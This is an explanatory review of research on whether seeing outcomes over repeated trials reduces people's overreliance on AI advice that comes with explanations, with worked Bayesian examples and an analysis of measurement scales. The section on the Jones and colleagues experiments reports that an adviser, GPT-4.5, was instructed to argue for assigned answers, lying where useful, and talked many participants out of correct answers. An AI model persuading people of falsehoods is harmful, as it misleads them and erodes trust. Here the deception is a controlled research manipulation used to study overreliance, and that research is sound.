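# Does seeing outcomes over repeated trials reduce overreliance on explained AI advice?

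## Explained advice, overreliance and outcome feedback

Many AI systems recommend an answer and leave a person to decide whether to accept it. Designers often add an explanation, such as highlighted words in a document or a short written argument, hoping it will help the person tell when the advice is sound. But people may accept explained advice more readily whether or not it is right.

Suppose someone answers twenty questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with help from an AI that explains its recommendations. On the third question, the AI recommends option C with a plausible two-sentence argument, the person picks C, and the screen then shows that the answer was B. By the end, the AI has been wrong seven times, each time with a plausible argument. Seeing these outcomes could change the person's behavior in different ways. They might simply follow the AI less. They might still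 follow it fairly often but stop giving it extra credit for its arguments. Or they might get better at telling the seven bad recommendations from the thirteen good ones. An experiment that measures one of these changes can easily be mistaken for evidence of another.

### The finding that raises the question

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answer 20 LSAT questions, with about 100 people in each condition. They made the AI adviser roughly as accurate as an unaided person (84% right on the reviews, 65% on the LSAT questions). In earlier studies the AI had been far more accurate than the humans, so anything that made people follow it more looked like an improvement.

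Every group with AI help saw a recommendation and a confidence score, and some groups also saw reasons. For the reviews, the reasons were highlighted phrases that counted toward the recommended label. For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers condensed the arguments for correct options from a preparation book, then wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same tone and at the same length, so wrong advice came with an argument about as polished as right advice did. Participants had some reason to be careful on the reviews, because a bonus began above 90% accuracy, which they could not reach by just copying the AI.

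Explanations barely changed overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's confidence score got 89% right and people who also saw reasons for the recommended label got 88%, a difference well within chance. But when the AI was right, people who saw reasons for its recommendation did better than people who saw only its confidence. When it was wrong, they did worse, at least on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions. The beer reviews had only two possible labels, so doing worse on wrong advice there means accepting more of it. The LSAT questions had four options, so some of the extra errors could be other wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. They ran their significance tests on overall accuracy and plotted the split by correctness, so the evidence for the direction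 of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) likewise found no detectable difference between the effect of explanations on following right advice and their effect on following wrong advice.

In the review task, participants learned after every round whether they had been correct. Because there were only two labels, this also revealed the correct answer and whether the AI had given it. For the LSAT questions, Bansal and colleagues mention only "a very similar procedure", so participants probably received feedback there too, but the paper doesn't say so explicitly. Those questions had four options, so a user who rejected the AI's choice and was told only that their own answer was wrong would still not know whether the AI had been right.

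The result on the beer reviews is an average over 50 rounds, during which people could watch the AI fail eight times. Any effect feedback had was not fast enough to bring the explanations' average influence down to zero. Bansal and colleagues report no analysis by trial that would show whether this influence weakened between the first review and the fiftieth. All conditions saw the examples in the same order, so any change over the session would mix learning with differences between early and late reviews. The study also had no group without feedback.

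Some people seem to have adjusted their reliance on the AI, though in both directions. One participant on the book reviews tried taking the AI's advice and "stopped after I got 2 incorrect answers". Another, on the beer reviews, began by deciding alone, got several wrong, and switched to following the AI every time. The book reviews are also the exception to the main pattern. When the AI was wrong on them, people who saw reasons for its recommendation did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on this task were obvious, and that participants learned from them to rely on it less. That plausibly explains why 30% of the book-review participants said they mostly ignored the AI, against 11% on the LSAT questions. It is a less convincing explanation of the 5% difference, because both groups saw the same mistakes and a general loss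 of faith should have lowered acceptance in both. The difference needs a further explanation, perhaps that the highlighted words made the errors easier to spot.

### Terms

*Overreliance* means accepting AI advice that is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's mistaken diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms, though its definition also covers handing over a decision that the AI should not be making. Researchers use the term in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, compares three classification schemes. One of them uses "beneficial over-reliance" for switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, which is not overreliance under the definition at the start of this paragraph.

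The *explanation effect* is the rate at which people accept advice with an explanation minus the rate at which they accept the same advice without one. When the advice is wrong, this difference is *explanation-driven overreliance*. People often accept wrong advice even without an explanation, sometimes because they would have made the same mistake alone, so the subtraction is needed to isolate the explanation's effect. If 60% of users accept a wrong recommendation without an explanation and 70% accept it with one, overreliance on the explained advice is 70%, but explanation-driven overreliance is 10 percentage points.

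A *misleading explanation* supports a wrong answer or misstates the reasons for an answer. The LSAT arguments for wrong options are misleading in the first sense. Highlighted words would also be misleading if they had little to do with how a model reached its label, even if the label were correct.

*Outcome feedback* means showing the user the correct answer after a decision, and so whether the AI was right. The AI's *track record* is its right and wrong answers on earlier trials, whether or not the user has seen them. Users may never discover that an adviser has a poor track record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learned to trust helpful advisers over unhelpful ones only when they got feedback.

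The *level of reliance* is how often, or how strongly, a user follows the AI across all cases. *Discrimination*, which is easily confused with it, is how much more often a user follows right advice than wrong advice. A user who accepts all advice has the highest possible level of reliance but no discrimination. Discrimination is also zero for a user who rejects all advice.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, accepting and rejecting are too coarse, and researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which records how far a user moves from a first estimate toward the AI's estimate. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) gives it in this form:

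weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) asked participants to predict whether a couple who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Suppose a participant first estimates a 40% chance, the AI predicts 80%, and the participant settles on 60%. The weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the participant didn't move, 1 means they fully adopted the AI's prediction, below 0 means they moved away from it, and above 1 means they went past it. The formula is undefined when the participant's first estimate equals the AI's prediction and unstable when the two are close, so Ahn and colleagues dropped cases in which they were less than 15 percentage points apart.

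The formula does not include the true outcome. The participant's move from 40% to 60% cut the error from 60 points to 40 if the couple went on a second date and raised it from 40 points to 60 if they did not, but the weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases. Ahn and colleagues chose the measure for this reason, because they wanted to study how far people follow an AI separately from how accurate the AI is. This property is a defect when measuring overreliance. If an AI's estimates are good half of the time, a user who fully adopts every good estimate and ignores every bad one has an average weight of 0.5, and so does a user who moves halfway every time.

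Measuring overreliance requires computing the weight people give to advice separately for correct and incorrect advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that earlier research often examines reliance on good and bad output separately. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts any positive weight as reliance and calculates separate reliance rates for correct and incorrect advice. This method shows overreliance but discards how far people moved toward the advice. Without such a split, a rise or fall in average weight after feedback is evidence only about the level of reliance.

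### Why reported trust cannot stand in for behaviour

How much people say they trust an AI explains only a small part of how they use its advice, although it is easier to measure than their behaviour. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong on four of the cases, and then gave them a trust questionnaire. Reported trust correlated at r = .25 with the rate of agreement with the AI and, among people who gave their own answer before seeing the advice, also at r = .25 with the rate of switching to the AI's answer. A correlation of that size explains about 6% of the variation in behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, r = .425, which explains about 18%.

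Both studies correlated trust with following the AI in general. Even a perfect correlation would show how much people relied on the AI but not whether the advice they followed was wrong. In the data from Spillner and colleagues, people who had to answer first went on to accept more wrong advice than people who saw the recommendation immediately, yet answering first had no overall effect on reported trust. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have missed the rise in overreliance. Spillner and colleagues withheld feedback after each case so as not to influence trust, so reported trust might track overreliance more closely among people who see outcomes, but their study gives no reason to assume that it does.

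### Three questions about repeated feedback

Any study in which people repeatedly see outcomes can therefore be checked for whether the level of reliance falls, whether the explanation effect falls, and whether discrimination improves. The invented figures below, for an AI that is right 65% of the time, show how reliance can fall without a smaller explanation effect or better discrimination.

| | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
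|---|---|---|
| Accept right advice, with explanation | 90% | 75% |
| Accept right advice, without explanation | 80% | 65% |
| Accept wrong advice, with explanation | 70% | 55% |
| Accept wrong advice, without explanation | 60% | 45% |
| Level of reliance, with explanation | 83% | 68% |
| Explanation effect | 10 points | 10 points |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points |

In this study, feedback cut overreliance on explained advice from 70% to 55%, but only because users became warier of all advice. An explanation still raised acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points, as it had before feedback, and users were no better at telling when to follow the advice. Over 100 explained recommendations, they accepted about five fewer wrong answers and about ten fewer right ones. This left them worse off, because on a multiple-choice test, rejecting a right answer always loses a mark,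 while rejecting a wrong one gains a mark only if the user then finds the correct option.

Other patterns are just as possible. If acceptance of explained advice fell to 80% when the advice was right and 60% when it was wrong, while acceptance of bare advice stayed at its early values, the explanation effect would be gone but discrimination would still be 20 points. Users would have learned to disregard the explanations but nothing about which advice is good. If acceptance of explained advice went to 90% when right and 50% when wrong, users would be getting information from the explanations. To tell these cases apart, a study needs a comparison group without explanations and must track acceptance of right and wrong advice separately over time in both groups.

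How much each change would help depends on where people lose points. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measured these losses in the LSAT data from Bansal and colleagues. They define reliance slightly differently, as the probability of following the AI when its answer differs from the human's own. They start with the best score a rational decision-maker could expect by choosing between the human's answer and the AI's on each question. They then calculate the best expected score for an equally rational decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The difference between these two scores is the loss from relying on the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between the second score and the participants' actual score is the loss from following the AI on the wrong questions.

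In every condition, participants followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would. But this lowered their scores very little, and nearly all of the loss came from poor discrimination. The main calculation assumes that the rational decision-maker in effect knows the pattern of right answers in the data, which inflates the room for improvement. Guo and colleagues say that their conclusions held under a more conservative estimate. On those data, feedback that only made people follow the AI less often would have recovered hardly any of the lost score.

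## What a user could learn from seeing outcomes

Outcome feedback could in principle recover both losses that Guo and colleagues measured, because it gives evidence about how often the AI is wrong and which recommendations to doubt. How much a person could learn in 20 or 50 trials can partly be calculated. A useful benchmark is a careful learner who starts with a definite belief about the AI and revises it by Bayes' rule after every outcome. If even this learner would still follow the AI after 20 trials, a 20-trial experiment that finds no fall in reliance is weak evidence that people fail to learn.

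### Learning how often the AI is wrong

Suppose a user expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, about as firmly as if they had already watched it get eight answers right and two wrong. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(8,2). The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, and *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses it for a person's changing trust in a robot. Each right answer adds one to the first number, each wrong answer adds one to the second, and the estimate is the first number divided by the sum of both. One right answer raises the estimate from 80% to 9/11, or 82%, and one wrong answer lowers it to 8/11, or 73%. The wrong answer moves the estimate four times as far, so a user who reacts more strongly to failures than to successes may be updating correctly.

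Now suppose that the AI is in fact right 60% of the time and the user alone is right 65% of the time. After n trials, the expected estimate of the AI's accuracy is

(8 + 0.6n) / (10 + n)

The estimate of the AI's accuracy is 70% after 10 trials and 67% after 20, and it falls to the learner's own 65% only after 30. Until then, the learner should go with the AI whenever the two disagree. Overall accuracy is enough to decide this because cases where both are right add equally to both accuracies, so whichever is right more often overall is also right more often when they disagree. After a 20-trial experiment in which the AI gave exactly 12 right answers, a perfect learner would therefore still estimate that the AI is more accurate.

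The order of the errors matters, though, because three wrong answers at the very start would lower the estimate to 62%, and the learner would stop following the AI for a while. If the experiment draws the AI's errors at random, about 40% of perfect learners will have seen 11 or fewer right answers by trial 20 and will have switched to their own judgment. Average reliance would then fall somewhat, even though the typical learner would still be following the AI. In any case, the delay loses few right answers. Following this AI for 30 questions gives 18 right answers on average, only 1.5 fewer than the 19.5 from working alone.

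The figure of 30 trials depends heavily on the assumptions. If the AI is right half of the time, the expected crossing comes after 10 trials. If the AI's accuracy is unchanged but the initial belief is twice as firm, equivalent to 20 earlier answers, the crossing comes after 60. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, estimated this firmness by asking people what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. When the replies were unusable, the researchers often assumed a firmness of ten earlier answers, as in Beta(8,2), so ten is a convenient figure that nobody has measured.

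People also start with different beliefs. In the same experiment, starting beliefs were about 8 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. A user who starts at 72% instead of 80%, and holds that belief just as firmly, would fall to 65% after 14 trials.

Actual users may well learn more slowly than the benchmark. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people do ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with an AI that was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. After every trial, participants saw the correct answer and then reported how likely they thought the AI was to be right on the next one. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayesian updating would have moved them.

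Taking half the step could mean at least two things for the user in the example. If the user counts each outcome as half an outcome, they stop following the AI after 60 trials. If they instead settle halfway between their starting belief and the Bayesian estimate, their estimate never falls below 70% and they never stop following the AI. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) fitted both kinds of model to the same data in *The Belief Update Gate*, but ten trials per task are too few to tell such models apart reliably. When they simulated users who underweight every outcome, their procedure picked the correct model only 8% of the time.

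In their reanalysis, 67.3% of the belief reports did not change after feedback. Among those that did, the average change was close to the full Bayesian step. The slow average may therefore come from many people who change nothing and a few who change a lot, though people may change their belief without moving the slider. By trial 10 of the example, a right answer should raise the estimate by only 1.4 points and a wrong one should lower it by 3.3, and some people won't bother to enter changes that small. But this can't explain all the unchanged reports, because people whose reports never changed in 30 trials ended each task about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with about 21 points for the others.

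Users also have to act on their beliefs about the AI's accuracy. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which operators accepted more advice from automation they judged more reliable. Biswas and colleagues likewise found that people let the AI answer more often when they believed it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in themselves. These relationships are gradual, whereas the perfect learner switches abruptly when the estimate crosses 65%. A gradual fall in reliance well before trial 30 is therefore compatible with learning, even though the perfect learner shows no such fall.

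### When the AI is better than the user

Feedback should often raise reliance. For example, a user might again be right 65% of the time alone but start with a Beta(6,4) belief, which puts the AI's accuracy at 60% when it is actually 80%. The user's expected estimate of the AI's accuracy passes 65% within four trials. From then on, the user should accept every recommendation, including the 20% that are wrong, unless something about a case reveals the error. This raises their accuracy from 65% to 80%, but it also raises their overreliance to its maximum.

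Counting only accepted wrong answers would make feedback appear harmful. Guo and colleagues avoid this by comparing the user's reliance with the level that maximizes the expected score. By their definition, this user does not over-rely, because nothing the user could see would have justified rejecting the wrong recommendations.

In the speed-dating experiment, Ahn and colleagues found signs of this kind of learning. Trust in the AI rose over time as users watched it predict accurately. But when following the AI had left users worse off than their own estimate would have, they trusted it less on the next case, and this drop was associated with a less accurate prediction. Both results come from exploratory analyses. Under the Beta model, trust should fall somewhat after an error, so a drop is a mistake only if it pushes the user's reliance below what the AI's whole track record supports.

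### Learning which explanations to believe

The learner so far has treated all recommendations alike. Explanations could allow something better if they tend to look different when the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and its explanation looks poor (vague, say, or beside the point) in half of the wrong cases and a tenth of the right ones. In 100 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Share wrong |
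|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation looks poor | 8 | 10 | 56% |
| Explanation looks fine | 72 | 10 | 12% |

A user who is right 65% of the time alone, on both kinds of case, should reject the 18 recommendations with poor explanations and accept the other 82. This gives 72 right answers from the AI and about 11.7 from the user, or 83.7 in total, compared with 80 for accepting everything. The user would still accept 10 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, but a careful user without explanations would have accepted all 20. Explanation-driven overreliance in this example is therefore minus 50 percentage points. Acceptance of right advice also falls, but only from 100% to 90%.

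Learning this from outcomes is slow. In 20 trials, a user will see about four errors, only about two of them with a poor explanation, and one or two right answers with a poor explanation. Two errors in three or four poorly explained answers are too few to show a pattern, and if errors fall at random, about one user in eight will see no wrong answer with a poor explanation in 20 trials. A user who began with the Beta(8,2) belief about poorly explained advice in particular would need to see about seven poorly explained answers before the expected estimate fell below 65%. At 18 such answers per 100 trials, that takes about 40 trials.

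Real users start with an advantage if they already suspect that a poor explanation suggests a wrong answer. But they also have to work out which feature to watch. Wrong answers might instead come with longer or more confident explanations, and four errors provide little evidence for telling these possibilities apart. If explanations look equally good whether the AI is right or wrong, as the arguments for the LSAT questions were designed to, users can't learn to spot errors from how polished the explanations are, however much feedback they get. They could still learn to check the content of the arguments.

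People can learn a cue of this kind under favorable conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 participants a one-second animation of colored dots, along with an AI's judgment of which color was most common and its confidence in that judgment. Each color had the same number of dots, so participants could judge whether the AI was right only from its confidence score. After each of 50 trials, they learned whether their judgment was correct. When high confidence went with right answers, participants at first accepted 72% of the AI's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. In the last ten trials, they accepted 90% and 18%, so the gap tripled from 24 percentage points to 72.

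This AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors, and an ideal observer could have used its confidence scores to judge 97% of the cases correctly. Neither is true of the poor-explanation example. A confidence score is also a single number, so it is much easier to compare across cases than a written argument.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that includes a user's baseline trust in the AI and sensitivity to its confidence. A wrong answer given with high confidence lowers both. A wrong answer given with low confidence also lowers baseline trust, but it raises sensitivity because the low confidence was warranted. In another group, the researchers reversed the cue, so that high confidence went with wrong answers. Accuracy still improved, from 42% to 69%, but 44% of the participants failed to learn the reversed rule. Explanations could pose the same difficulty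 if an AI's most polished arguments were most often wrong, since users would first have to give up the reasonable expectation that a polished argument is more likely to be right.

### Separating the two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues call the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely *reliance loss*, and the loss from following it on the wrong cases *discrimination loss*. The table shows both losses for three users facing the 100 cases above. To keep the arithmetic simple, it counts reliance over all recommendations, not just disagreements. It also gives each loss in points, whereas Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining human and AI.

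| User | Advice followed | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects advice with poor explanations | 82% | 83.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows all advice | 100% | 80.0 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Follows 82% of advice at random | 82% | 77.3 | 0 | 6.4 |

If feedback made the user who follows everything more skeptical but no better at spotting bad advice, that user could end up in the bottom row, with the ideal level of reliance but a lower score than before. Relying less on the AI in general helps when the AI is worse than the user, but when the AI is better, it helps only if the reduction is concentrated on bad advice. The user in the middle row, who follows everything, has no discrimination but also no discrimination loss, because that level of reliance leaves no choices about which advice to follow.

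The first two rows differ by 3.7 points, which is how much someone could gain by making perfect use of how the explanations look. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls such a difference the value of information, meaning the best expected score with a signal minus the best expected score without it. Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation has no value for their fully rational decision-maker, who already sees the case and the recommendation and knows how both relate to the truth, because the explanation is derived from the same material. It has value for people because they cannot work all of that out for themselves.

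The same assumption makes the benchmark too strict as a test of learning. Guo and colleagues' decision-maker knows from the first trial that poorly explained advice is wrong 56% of the time, but a user has to learn this from outcomes. Even the perfect learner in the Beta example would have a reliance loss of 5 points per 100 questions for the first 30 trials.

The kinds of loss don't have separate remedies either. Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People who were told how accurate the AI was had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw highlighted words, but a similar reliance loss, even though accuracy information might be expected to correct mainly how much people rely on the AI.

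### Four accounts of explanations and feedback

These calculations describe what a user should learn. How feedback changes the explanation effect depends on how explanations influence people, and there are four simple possibilities. The invented figures below assume that, before feedback, users accept wrong advice 70% of the time with an explanation and 60% of the time without one.

| Account | Accepted with explanation, after feedback | Accepted without | Explanation effect |
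|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 45% | 45% | 0 points |
| Persistence | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Cushioning | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| Separate influences | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

*Erosion* would occur if explanations worked by making the AI seem more accurate overall, because the track record would gradually outweigh the first impression. Suppose that users who see explanations start with a Beta(8,2) belief about the AI's accuracy, and those who don't see them start with Beta(7,3). The gap between their estimates is 10 percentage points at first, 5 after ten shared outcomes, and about 3 after 20.

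*Persistence* would occur if people judged each recommendation by the argument given for it and largely ignored earlier outcomes. Neither the level of reliance nor the explanation effect would change.

*Cushioning* means that users' reliance on advice falls less after an error when the advice is explained, perhaps because a mistake with an understandable reason seems more forgivable. Researchers have looked for this pattern in financial advice. With cushioning, the explanation effect would grow as errors accumulated. Overreliance on explained advice could still fall, as it does in the table, so researchers could mistake cushioning for erosion if their study had no group that gets advice without explanations.

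If outcomes and explanations are *separate influences* whose effects add up, feedback lowers acceptance by the same amount with and without explanations. The explanation effect stays the same, as it does under persistence, so only the level of reliance distinguishes the two cases. To attribute a change in that level to the outcomes, a study also needs a group that doesn't see them, because users can revise their view of an adviser without feedback, for example based on how often it agrees with them.

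A user could also learn to spot poor explanations, which none of the four accounts describes. The explanation effect for that user would become negative on wrong advice and change much less on right advice. Averaged over all advice, this could look like erosion, even though the user is paying more attention to explanations than before.

### Percentage points and odds

Whether two influences add up depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose people accept 60% of wrong advice with an explanation and 40% without one early in a study, and 20% and 10% by the end. The effect of the explanation has halved, from 20 percentage points to 10.

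The odds of acceptance are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting. Early on, they are 60/40 = 1.5 with an explanation and 40/60 = 0.67 without, so the explanation multiplies the odds by 2.25. At the end, they are 20/80 = 0.25 and 10/90 = 0.11, so the explanation still multiplies them by 2.25. In percentage points, however, its effect falls from 20 to 10. A researcher using percentage points would therefore report that the explanation's effect weakened as users saw outcomes, while one using odds would report that explanations and seeing outcomes influence acceptance separately.

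Percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, so when few people accept the advice anyway, even a strong influence can add only a few points. Equal changes in percentage points can also be unequal changes in odds. In an example from *Classification of Companion Diagnostics*, a paper on matching patients to drugs, rises from 50% to 65% and from 75% to 90% are both 15 points, but they multiply the odds by 1.86 and 3.00. This mismatch often arises because researchers commonly analyze yes-or-no decisions with logistic regression, which adds up influences on the logarithm of the odds. *Non-significant p-values?* explains that a logistic model with no interaction between two factors still produces unequal differences when the researcher converts its results back to probabilities. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* makes a similar point about people's tendency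 to believe statements they have seen before, where two influences can add up on one scale and interact on another.

Percentage points are the better scale for measuring harm because they translate directly into the number of wrong answers accepted. Odds may be closer to how the influences combine in a person's judgment. Li and Steyvers built their model on log-odds, but a good fit for that model doesn't show that explanations work the same way. A study that reports all four acceptance rates lets readers calculate the effect of explanations on both scales. On either scale, readers can see whether that effect has fallen to zero or turned negative, as it would for a user who had learned to reject poorly explained advice.

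## Experiments with a language model that argues for its answer

Unlike highlighted words and prewritten arguments, a chatbot can answer a user's objections. In four preregistered experiments, Jones and colleagues had people discuss five reasoning questions with an adviser that tried to persuade them of a particular answer. The third experiment comes closest to testing whether feedback reduces the influence of explanations, because it randomized both the feedback and whether the advice came with an argument.

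### How four conversations create a track record

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls). The questions were hard enough that participants in the first two experiments got 49% right on average, about what guessing would give.

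Each participant then discussed five of these questions with "an advisor". In the first three experiments, this was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. It was told to persuade the participant to accept an assigned answer, by lying if that helped. Participants knew that the advisor might be wrong, but their instructions didn't mention that it was a language model or that it had been assigned an answer to argue for. Conversations could last up to five minutes, though in the first experiment they averaged just over one minute. Afterwards, participants answered the question again.

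The first four conversations set the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed adviser in two, and an unhelpful adviser in none. For each participant, the researchers picked two questions the person had confidently answered correctly and two they had confidently answered incorrectly. In every condition, the adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so participants couldn't tell a helpful adviser from an unhelpful one by counting agreements.

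How often participants accepted the advice in these four conversations can't measure the effect of the adviser's record, because the helpful adviser always defended a true answer and the unhelpful adviser a false one. The fifth conversation removed that difference. The adviser disagreed with the participant's first answer regardless of its record, and Jones and colleagues counted how many participants switched to the adviser's answer. In Experiments 1 and 2, the final question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the adviser argued for the right answer with about half the participants and for the wrong one with the rest.

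### The same record with and without feedback

The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after every conversation. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answer. The table shows how many switched to the adviser's answer on the final question.

| Adviser's record | With feedback (Experiment 1) | Without feedback (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful (4 of 4 right) | 95% | 90% |
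| Mixed (2 of 4 right) | 80% | 88% |
| Unhelpful (0 of 4 right) | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. With feedback, their persuasiveness differed by 34 percentage points. The difference between the experiments was statistically significant for the gap between helpful and unhelpful records, but not for the gap between helpful and mixed records.

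These figures combine right and wrong advice, so they measure overall reliance. Overreliance was common, though. In Experiment 1, when the adviser had a helpful record, 96% of participants switched when it argued for a wrong answer. Accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

It is harder to say whether 61% is too high after four errors. A careful learner who began with the Beta(8,2) belief from the earlier example would still put the adviser's accuracy at 8/14, or 57%. Average confidence on these final questions was 21% on a scale where 0 means a pure guess. That corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right, so such a learner would find the choice between their own answer and the adviser's close to a toss-up. People this unsure might also switch about 40% of the time by chance, according to the baseline that Jones and colleagues used. But participants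 judged the unhelpful adviser much more harshly than the careful learner would. They rated their willingness to follow it in real life at 2.5 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers at 5.9 out of 7, so they had good reason to follow it less than they did.

The change over the four introductory conversations looks like learning from feedback. The figures below cover only the conversations in Experiment 1 in which the adviser disagreed with the participant.

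| Adviser's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 80% | 95% |
| Mixed | 77% | 54% |
| Unhelpful | 56% | 35% |

In Experiment 2, persuasion did not change systematically across conversations for any kind of adviser. In Experiment 1, part of the gap between helpful and unhelpful advisers appeared in the first conversation, before the adviser had a record, so that part may reflect the difference between defending true and false answers. Each percentage is also based on only about 20 people. Persuasion by the unhelpful adviser rose from 35% in the fourth conversation to 61% in the fifth, probably because people felt unsure about the final question, so the fifth conversation can't be treated as continuing the earlier trend.

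Participants without feedback rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 versus 3.0 out of 7), but they followed both equally often.

The two experiments ran at different times, so their participants might have differed in motivation or attitudes toward AI. Comparing the two experiments therefore gives weaker evidence than Experiment 3, which compared randomly assigned groups.

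### Arguments compared with bare hints

In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 psychology students to eight groups. Half of the groups talked with the adviser as before. The others saw a single line from "the LLM Assistant" that gave its recommended answer without reasons. Within each half, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants either saw the correct answers or didn't.

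The final question was also a harder test, because it was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always recommended the wrong answer. Every switch was therefore overreliance. If the conversation counts as an explanation, explanation-driven overreliance is the conversation rate minus the hint rate. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

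| Adviser's record | Feedback | Switched after conversation | Switched after bare hint | Difference | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Yes | 67% | 25% | 42 points | 6.1 |
| Helpful | No | 38% | 19% | 19 points | 2.6 |
| Unhelpful | Yes | 21% | 6% | 15 points | 4.2 |
| Unhelpful | No | 48% | 16% | 32 points | 4.8 |

When the adviser had an unhelpful record, feedback cut overreliance sharply. It kept 27 in every 100 people from being talked out of a correct answer in conversation, and 10 in every 100 from following a bare hint. The extra overreliance caused by the conversation fell from 32 percentage points to 15. But the conversation multiplied the odds of switching by almost as much with feedback (4.2) as without it (4.8). Feedback roughly halved the harm done by the arguments, yet there is little sign that people gave arguments less weight once they knew how bad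 the adviser was. They had become more skeptical of anything it recommended, so a similar increase in the odds made fewer additional people switch.

Of the four accounts set out earlier, the one with separate influences on the odds scale best fits the results in these cells. Persistence fits poorly because overreliance fell, and complete erosion fits poorly because the conversation still added 15 points. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that the adviser's record and the conversation have additive effects.

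The groups were too small to show whether feedback reduces the effect of explanations. Each had between 39 and 61 people, so the 6% who followed an unhelpful hint despite feedback were about three students. The explanation effect was 17 points smaller with feedback, but assuming 50 people per group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 22 points. Feedback might have shrunk the effect by as much as 39 points or increased it by as much as 5. It could have cut the factor by which the conversation multiplied the odds to about a sixth of its size without feedback, or raised it more than fourfold. The preregistered tests did not compare the explanation effect with and without feedback.

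One preregistered test examined whether feedback widens the gap between helpful and unhelpful advisers more when they argue than when they only give hints. Feedback moved the gap from −10 to 46 points when advisers argued and from 3 to 19 points when they gave hints. The three-way interaction was not significant (p = .31), but this does not show that arguing makes no difference. Measured in odds, feedback's effect on the gap was estimated at about three times as large when advisers argued as when they gave hints, and the data are compatible with anything from a third as large to about 25 times as large.

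The choice of scale matters here too. In percentage points, feedback widened the gap by 40 points more in conversation than with hints, with a margin of error of roughly 33 points. A researcher who had planned the test on that scale might well have reported an interaction. Jones and colleagues also analyzed the change in participants' confidence as a secondary measure, and the same interaction was borderline (p = .059). It is still unclear whether people learn more from outcomes when an adviser gives reasons.

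Among people who saw outcomes and had an unhelpful adviser, the adviser's wrong answers persuaded 61% in the first introductory conversation and 42% in the fourth. For bare hints, the figures were 29% and 4%. Only the fall for hints was statistically significant. The gap between conversation and hint was 32 points at the start and 38 points three trials later, so these figures give no sign that the arguments' added effect shrank. With about 25 people behind each figure, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline in the gap.

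### When feedback makes a wrong argument more convincing

After receiving feedback on an adviser with a helpful record, 67% of participants let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been almost certain about, compared with 38% without feedback. Seeing outcomes therefore raised overreliance by 29 percentage points. It also increased the extra effect of the conversation from 19 points to 42.

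Much of this was probably reasonable. By design, every participant had been confidently wrong on two of the first four questions. The feedback showed them this, and also that the adviser had been right on all four. That gave them good grounds to defer, and from their point of view the error on the fifth question was bad luck.

However, the bare hints had the same perfect record, and only 25% of people followed the final one. If the record alone had made people switch, the final hint should have persuaded about as many as the conversation did. The record seems to have made people more willing to believe an argument.

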